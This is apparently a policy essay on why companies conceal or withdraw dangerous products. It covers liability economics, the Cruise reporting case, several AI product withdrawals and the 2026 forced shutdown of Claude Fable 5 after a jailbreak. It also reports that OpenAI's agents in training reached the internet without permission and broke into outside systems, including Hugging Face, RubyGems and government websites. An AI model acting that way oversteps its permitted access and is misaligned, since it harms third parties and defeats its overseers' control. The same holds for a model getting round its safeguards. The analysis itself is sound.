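The criminal case also contradicts part of Quinn Emanuel's findings. The firm, which interviewed only Cruise's side, blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The charge concerns the written report, so the admission does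 not establish what Cruise showed the DMV.

The suspension probably cost much more than the penalties, but the record does not show how much of that cost was due to the car's behaviour and how much to Cruise's lack of candour. Regulators could have justified a suspension even if Cruise had been candid, because the car dragged a person it could not detect. Candour might have made the suspension shorter. The software repair was ready within about a month, but the DMV also wanted Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete footage, and Cruise had to replace many of the people who dealt with regulators.

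GM had spent much of its $10 billion before the accident, and it attributed its exit to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The $10 billion therefore shouldn't be counted as a cost of the concealment. Losing the permit may have weakened Cruise against its competitors, but nobody can say how long GM would have kept funding it otherwise.

### The incentive to conceal

A company that reports a dangerous fault may give the regulator the evidence it needs to order a withdrawal. Cruise had a lot to lose from such an order. Its 3 October meeting with the DMV's director had been scheduled before the accident to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet. After its employees stayed silent, whatever their intentions, the driverless service ran for three more weeks with the fault still in the software.

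The fine needed to make reporting worthwhile depends on the cost of withdrawing the product and the chance that the authorities would find out anyway. Suppose that a report would certainly lead to a withdrawal that costs the company *L*. If the company stays silent, the authorities find out with probability *p*, and the company then loses *L* and also pays a fine *F*. The expected cost of silence is *p*(*L* + *F*), so reporting is cheaper only if *F* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If the withdrawal costs $100 million and the chance of discovery is 90 percent, the fine has to exceed about $11 million, five times what Cruise paid in penalties. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the fine has to exceed $100 million.

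Real decisions are less stark. An early report may lead to a repair instead of a withdrawal, while a late discovery can lead to a longer suspension and more claims from injured people. Both give a company more reason to report early, but a company that delays keeps earning money until someone finds out.

Reporting rules can also discourage a company from looking for faults. Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer has a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or skip it, if only the assessment's results trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They add that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say little.

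### Penalties, leniency and whistleblowers

The most direct remedy is to raise the fines for failing to report. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover could outweigh the cost of a short withdrawal even for a large developer, but California's $1 million could not. Either fine applies only if the law required a report, and these definitions are so narrow that a company can often argue that no report was required. A regulator that also issues permits can make a stronger threat. The DMV treated Cruise's omission as a separate ground for suspending its permits, which put the company's whole Californian business at risk.

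Leniency is meant to encourage companies to report early by reducing their punishment. The Justice Department gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings, sharing privileged documents and parting with the employees responsible. But Cruise did these things only after learning that the government was investigating. Such credit encourages a company to cooperate once it is under suspicion, but gives it much less reason to report a problem before then.

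The Code of Practice goes a little further by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers, although act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The Commission can still act on the facts in the report, including by restricting the model. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous and aggregated form. That could work well for near misses, but when a product may have to be withdrawn, the regulator needs to know which product it is.

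Whistleblower protection helps employees report a danger even when the company decides not to. The Code calls for such protection (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*), and the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety and report a catastrophic danger, but an accident like Cruise's would not meet that standard. Under US vehicle safety law, an employee whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10 to 30 percent of the money as a reward. For NHTSA's penalty against Cruise, that would have been $150,000 to $450,000.

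Even a well-protected employee can only report an omission if they realise that the authorities are missing something. At Cruise, several of the people who briefed officials had not watched the full video before doing so, and others believed that the DMV had seen it. The omission came to light because Cruise had shown the same video to several agencies, which shared what they knew with each other. Arnold and Llerena want governments to share incident reports more widely for similar reasons, but some state laws limit what a state may share about a developer's internal use of its models.

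## What a developer gains and loses by withdrawing

A developer that knows its product is dangerous has to choose between keeping it on sale and withdrawing it. If the developer cares only about its own interests, it withdraws when

*p*(*L* + *F*) + *R* > *W*

Here *L* is the damages a court would make it pay to victims, and *F* is the fines. The developer pays these only with probability *p*, the chance that someone traces the harm to the product and a court or regulator holds the developer responsible. *R* is the business it loses because staying on sale damages its reputation. *W* is the profit and the customers it loses by withdrawing. Customers can become attached to a product, as OpenAI learned from the protests when it removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. (In the earlier example about reporting, *L* meant the cost of a withdrawal, which is *W* here.)

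The left side includes only costs that a withdrawal would avoid. Compensation for people the product has already hurt doesn't count, because the developer owes it either way.

Suppose a product will cause $300 million of harm if it stays on sale, *p* is 0.3, and *R* is $20 million. Withdrawing it would cost the developer $150 million, but users would lose little because they could easily switch to something else. The table shows how the decision changes with the legal rules and the developer's wealth.

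| Situation | Cost of staying on sale ($ millions) | Cost of withdrawing ($ millions) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages equal the harm, no fine | 0.3 × 300 + 20 = 110 | 150 | Keep selling |
| The same damages and a fine of 300 | 0.3 × 600 + 20 = 200 | 150 | Withdraw |
| Damages multiplied by 1/*p*, no fine | 0.3 × 1,000 + 20 = 320 | 150 | Withdraw |
| The developer can pay only 200 in all | 0.3 × 200 + 20 = 80 | 150 | Keep selling |

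In the first row the developer keeps selling a product that does twice as much harm as its removal would cost.

### The chance of escaping liability

If a company always had to pay for the harm it caused, it would treat that harm as one of its own costs. In the example, keeping the product on sale would then cost the developer $320 million, so it would withdraw the product. It keeps selling because it expects to escape liability 70 percent of the time.

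*p* can be low even without a cover-up. If 80 percent of victims realise that the product harmed them, 60 percent of those sue and 60 percent of the lawsuits succeed, *p* is about 0.29. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice may never connect it with the harm that followed. A developer may also be able to blame the user for a jailbreak, or the deployer for how it set up the product.

One response is to rely on regulators instead of lawsuits. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that should guide this choice: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge of the risk often favours liability, since a developer usually knows its product better than a regulator does. If the harm in the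 example were only $100 million, a regulator that overestimated it and ordered a withdrawal would impose a cost of $150 million to prevent $100 million of harm. The second and third considerations favour regulation, because an order takes the product off the market even if the developer expects to pay little or nothing in court.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a mathematical model to show that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone does not reduce risk to the right level because the regulator knows too little, and liability alone does not because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay.

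The reporting duties and whistleblower rewards described above can also raise *p*. If damages equal the harm and there is no fine, the developer in the example withdraws once *p* exceeds about 43 percent.

### Fines and multiplied damages

A legislature can also raise the amount at stake without changing *p*. In the example, any fine above about $133 million is enough to make the developer withdraw.

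Courts in the United States can achieve something similar with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula sets total damages at the harm multiplied by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the injurer is held liable. If *p* is 0.3, a developer found liable for $300 million of harm pays $1 billion. Its expected payment is then 0.3 × $1 billion, which equals the harm.

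American courts do not follow this formula. They usually require especially blameworthy conduct before they award punitive damages, while the formula depends only on the chance of escape. An honest developer with a fault that is hard to trace would pay a large multiple of the harm under the formula, but probably no punitive damages in court. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If they are limited to nine times, the total cannot exceed ten times the harm, which is less than the formula requires when *p* is below 10 percent.

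*Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the full multiplier is almost never necessary, because smaller penalties can often deter equally well. The example fits this view, because about $434 million in damages and fines is enough to make the developer withdraw, less than half of what the formula requires. But to find that number, a court would have to know how much the developer would lose by withdrawing. The multiplier requires only the harm and *p*, although *p* is also hard to estimate.

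Very high damages can also drive products that do more good than harm off the market. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find an innovative product harder to judge than a familiar one. A new product may be safer overall but bring a new kind of risk, and if courts are biased against new risks, companies have less reason to develop such products.

### Developers that cannot pay

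Fines and multiplied damages do little to deter a company that can't pay them. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, since nobody can collect more. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage.

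Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *a*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *H* the harm an accident causes. The best level of precaution for society minimises *x* + *a*(*x*)*H*. But a company with assets *y* smaller than *H* can lose only *y*, so if it is risk-neutral and has to pay for every accident, it minimises *x* + *a*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore takes too few precautions, and with very small assets it takes none.

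This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that this rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because adequate care frees it from liability instead of just making an accident less likely. But a developer that has taken adequate care owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so lawsuits give it no reason to withdraw a product that is still too dangerous.

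In the last row of the table, the developer can pay only $200 million, so raising the damages or the fine changes nothing. Raising *p* still works, because the developer withdraws once *p* exceeds 65 percent. This is a good reason to distinguish companies that escape detection from those that run out of money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise earlier writers for treating the two problems as the same.

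Insurance could make more money available to victims, but companies that cannot pay full damages have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because a covered company has less reason to prevent accidents. An insurer can counter this by charging careful companies less, but only if it can check their precautions cheaply. It would probably be easier for an insurer to verify that a developer has installed a filter than to judge whether the developer tested its model thoroughly.

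Governments can require companies to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that either requirement may improve decisions about risky activities, but may also exclude companies that should be allowed to operate but have few assets. In AI, such a rule would mainly affect start-ups, which can distribute a dangerous product widely long before they could pay for the harm. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that had been sued over the deaths of minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

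### Can customers replace the courts?

If *R* is large enough, a developer withdraws a dangerous product even when nobody can sue it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give several examples of how strongly customers can react:

- The painkiller Tylenol fell from 35 to 5 percent of its market in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules.
- Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 percent in 1996, after a bacterial contamination killed one person and made sixty ill.
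- Audi's sales in the US fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

A later government study blamed Audi's drivers, so customers can also punish a company for a fault its product may not have.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. Journalists and regulators pay attention to these products anyway, so lawsuits add little safety. Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found that product liability did not measurably improve safety. The two sides in a lawsuit also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

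Polinsky and Shavell expect a weaker reaction from customers when the harm is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. Customers also have less reason to leave when the product hurts someone else, so they see a stronger case for liability towards strangers, such as fishermen whose catch an oil spill destroys. AI products can harm strangers too, including the people whom xAI's chatbot Grok depicted in sexual images without their consent.

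Goldberg and Zipursky reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence is much too thin to justify abandoning liability. They argue that the few existing studies use rough measures and that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. They cite a study of car safety which found that liability contributed to most of the improvements it examined. Another study, based on interviews with executives at large companies, found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though companies often couldn't tell from it what to change.

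Their best argument is that customers can react only after they learn of a danger, and by then the product may have hurt many people. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Firestone's worldwide sales then fell by half, according to research that Polinsky and Shavell themselves cite. That punishment was severe but came too late to prevent those deaths.

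Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that reputation works independently of the courts. Journalists may learn about a danger from a lawsuit, and their articles can then attract regulators and drive away customers. *R* in the inequality therefore depends partly on whether victims can sue. If a legislature abolished liability because *R* was already large, *R* might shrink.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny that they ever proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also note that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study showing that product liability has reduced accident rates and do not discuss its legal costs. Both objections are fair, but the lack of such a study may be due more to the difficulty of measuring the effect than to its size. The dispute also gives little guidance on AI products that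 cause delayed or hidden harm, since Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect customers to react weakly to such harm.

### Share prices after recalls

Share prices are one way to measure what a recall costs a company. If investors expect lost sales and lawsuits, the company's market value should fall by more than the cost of the repairs. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reported such losses for both car and drug recalls, and concluded that they were enough to deter companies from making dangerous products.

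Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the result for cars and disputed it, finding little evidence of significant losses. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 large recalls by American carmakers between 1967 and 1983, leaving out those that the *Wall Street Journal* had foreshadowed. Over the day of the announcement and the day before, share prices fell by 0.64 percent compared with their normal movement, fairly close to the 0.81 percent fall that Jarrell and Peltzman had found over a slightly longer period.

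About a week after the announcement, however, share prices rose by 1.11 percent over two days, which more than made up for the loss. Jarrell and Peltzman's calculations had not covered that rebound. Bromiley and Marcus admit that the rebound may be an anomaly. They also found that the fall was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the US vehicle safety agency enforced the recall law most vigorously. The share price rose in about 40 percent of the recalls, so a manager who remembered only a few could easily conclude that investors did not mind them.

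Later studies disagree on whether recalls lower stock prices. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* found no statistically significant effect from 201 American car recalls between 1980 and 2016. But Hartley's *Academic Work On the Stock Price Impact of Product Recalls* describes a study of 296 recalls of various products over ten years that found significant losses, especially for car and drug companies.

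A large fall in the share price would not necessarily encourage withdrawals. Fear of such a fall gives a company a reason to test its product properly before launch, but also a reason to delay announcing a withdrawal once the product is on sale. The fall is part of *W* unless investors would soon have learned of the fault from someone else.

Bromiley and Marcus also estimated what Ford gained and lost by selling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. A government investigation in 1978 counted 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. By their estimate, Ford gained between $28.9 million and $54.6 million in 1981 dollars by leaving the tank unchanged and launching the car early, and lost $23.6 million to $33.6 million in the resulting lawsuits. Without the threat of a recall, Ford would have made a net gain of $5.3 million to $21 million.

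The recall of 1.5 million cars then cost between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. In the inequality, a forced recall works like a fine. The defective car would have been unprofitable if Ford had expected a forced recall with a probability of about 15 percent. A probability that high was not a safe assumption. Figures for 1981 to 1987 from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, show that only 11 percent of the vehicles and parts that the agency wanted recalled were recalled.

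The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of the lawsuits. Bromiley and Marcus assumed about $500,000 for each case that was still open. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a teenager burned in a Pinto, more than twice the highest estimate of Ford's gain. But the judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

### Three quick withdrawals

Lawsuits and fines played little visible part in three well-known AI withdrawals, so these cases mainly test whether reputation is enough.

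Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts, on 15 November 2022. A free online demo could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Users soon posted convincing nonsense that the model had written, including an article on the history of bears in space, and found that it attributed invented papers to real scientists. Meta took the demo down two days after the launch.

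The demo earned no money and, like Microsoft's Tay, had no business customers, so *W* was close to zero. *R* was considerable because Meta had presented the model as a tool for scientists, who were well placed to spot and publicise its errors. Meta left the model's files online for researchers, so it lost even less by withdrawing the demo, but copies stayed in use.

Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented references, and kept it online. OpenAI had warned users about such errors and had not promised a scientific tool, so it risked less damage to its reputation by keeping ChatGPT available. It would also have given up much more by withdrawing it, since ChatGPT attracted a million users within days.

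Most developers can also take steps short of full withdrawal. Suppose the developer in the worked example could remove one feature for $30 million and prevent $200 million of the harm. With *p* at 0.3 and no fine, removing the feature would save it $60 million in expected damages, so it would do so even if its reputation did not benefit. Withdrawing the rest of the product would cost another $120 million and prevent only $100 million of harm, so keeping the rest on sale would be better for society too.

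On 22 February 2024, about three weeks after introducing an image generator in its chatbot Gemini, Google suspended pictures of people but left the rest of Gemini running. The generator had been producing historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where this made no sense. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within weeks, but Google only began restoring it in late August, at first for paying customers.

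Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 4 percent on 26 February, two trading days after the suspension, and had recovered by the end of March. Many commentators blamed Gemini, but a single day's trading cannot show whether investors disliked the pictures, disliked the suspension, or had begun to doubt that Google could compete in AI.

Apple took longer to act. Its iPhones used AI to summarise notifications, and in December 2024 one summary of BBC news falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC complained publicly on 13 December. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, which would have cost it almost nothing. After more false headlines, it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software on 16 January 2025, and for everyone else later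 that month. It brought them back later in 2025 with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

Apple had advertised its AI features as a reason to buy a new iPhone, so even a partial withdrawal was embarrassing. The false headlines also hurt the BBC's reputation more directly than Apple's, because they appeared under the BBC's name. The BBC could not punish Apple by taking its business elsewhere, but it could report each new mistake to an audience of millions, which few of the people harmed by an AI product can do.

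## Switching off a model by government order: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Meta, Google and Apple chose when to withdraw their products, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government imposed export controls on the models, and Anthropic switched both off for all users the same evening, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

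### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 without its safeguards "could be misused to cause serious damage".

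Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and promptly told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

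Government officials first spent hours on 12 June asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain. Anthropic kept the models online. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

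### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

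US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A developer that already verified its users' citizenship could have complied by restricting access instead of suspending the models globally.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, binds the company immediately, without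 public consultation. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

### Customers and cloud platforms

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it without warning, even if all their staff were American. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most could switch to another, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that called Fable 5 automatically and to check whether an intermediary was still sending requests to it. It also warned that a replacement model might need a new review under a company's policies or its promises to customers.

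Anthropic gave 1 July as the date for restoring its own services, but promised customers who get Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform only that it would restore access "as quickly as possible". Contracts were little help in the meantime. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that they typically offer credits for short outages and may let a customer leave after a long one, but this suspension fell in between.

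One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

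### How serious was the jailbreak?

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. The letter mentioned no specific incident. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller justification the next day, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and he considered any bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused.

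There is a reasonable case for suspending a model while experts are still arguing about a jailbreak, because the government can lift a suspension after a few weeks but nobody can undo a cyberattack that happens in the meantime. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. Officials also trusted the company less by then. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

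Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said that the technique had uncovered a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

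The company also objected to the standard behind the order. It believes no developer can currently make a model resist every jailbreak. It argued that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions. But Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic ran the comparison with other models. That comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it does not rule out that a more determined attacker would have got further with the same technique. If the comparison is right, however,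 the shutdown did little to hinder foreign spies, because they could have used Kimi K2.7, which US export controls on Anthropic do not affect.

Whether Anthropic "refused to fix" the jailbreak depends partly on timing. It eventually fixed the jailbreak with a new classifier, which it developed over about the next two weeks. It could not have done this in 90 minutes, so on the afternoon of 12 June its only real choice was whether to take the models offline.

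### Objections to the procedure

Several lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Fable 5's users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

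The government could reply that giving a foreign developer access to Claude amounts to handing over the technology, because the developer can train its own model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable code, yet the export rules do not treat showing the machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

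Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal basis plausible because the rules define "technology" broadly enough that it might include a model's answers if they helped someone build cyberattack tools. But he criticises the lack of any standard for such orders and wants Congress to create one. Earlier that month, Amodei had argued for a similar system, in which the government could block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

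Favouritism was a real concern. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls. An official told Axios that the administration had singled out Anthropic's models because no others had reached the level of Mythos. But if Anthropic's tests are correct, the jailbreak had revealed nothing above that level.

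Two Democratic and two Republican legislators sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had shown Anthropic the evidence, and what would persuade it to lift the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control agency, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call. He added that such letters do not need other departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026).

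### The terms of return

On 26 June the government allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure does not cover other jailbreaks. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The restored product is slightly less useful to customers because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many.

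The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, their assessment is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the original order.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic goes further by promising the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promises to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

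The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle because the two sides had no shared measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft scale in early July, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

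| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

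The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is automatically level 0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before then would have been serious. Today the same output would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

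Amazon's jailbreak would probably also score zero, based on Anthropic's account of its tests. The scale gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic made against the government in June. That does not make the scale wrong, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that only repeats what free tools can do. But the score depends on which other models the tester tries and how much effort the tester puts in, so it matters who does the testing.

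*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from different developers and rate its severity. The response could then range from a simple repair to cutting off public access. CNAS's scale, like Anthropic's draft, has four criteria, but one of them is whether the jailbreak still works during long autonomous tasks, which Anthropic's draft does not score separately.

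### Why Anthropic obeyed at once

Anthropic had resisted the informal request for hours but carried out the formal order in less than five. It still expected little harm from the jailbreak, so the expected damages *L* in the previous section's inequality remained small. Before the letter, there was no fine *F* for refusing. The letter changed that by threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties", which Anthropic had almost no chance of escaping because any official could check whether Fable 5 still answered.

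Anthropic could also afford to comply. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch left its forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at about $93 billion, because the models that earned most of the money were still on sale. It lowered the chance of a stock market listing before late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, and Anthropic went public in November. Openly defying the government would surely have alarmed investors more than a suspension did.

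The case is weak evidence of how a developer behaves after its product has hurt someone. The government acted against possible misuse, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. There were no victims to compensate, and the company believed there would be none, though that belief may have been self-serving. A developer that knows of real injuries faces lawsuits as well as regulators, and may withdraw its product without an order.

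The order showed how quickly a government can force a hosted model offline by threatening severe penalties, even on a disputed legal basis. This may change what other developers do before a release. A June executive order had invited them to share their most capable models with the government in advance, but did not require it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they decline. On the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI announced that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested.

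## Stopping before release: OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in late July 2026 and again in September, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so without an order like the one Anthropic received. Before these decisions, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing had repeatedly reached the internet without permission and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the best-known break-in, and in early September it released the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

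### What the agents did and when the public found out

Most of the known incidents happened between May and July, but the public did not learn of many until September.

| Incident | Date | When OpenAI noticed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages on RubyGems | 11 May | Unclear | Outside researchers, 11 September |
| Messages on a German wiki | From the spring | Weeks before it became public | Outside researchers, 4 September |
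| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Attacks affecting US and Australian government websites | By 20 July | Unclear | In the news by 23 September |
| Unauthorised queries to a public chatbot | 20 September | Within five days | OpenAI, 25 September |

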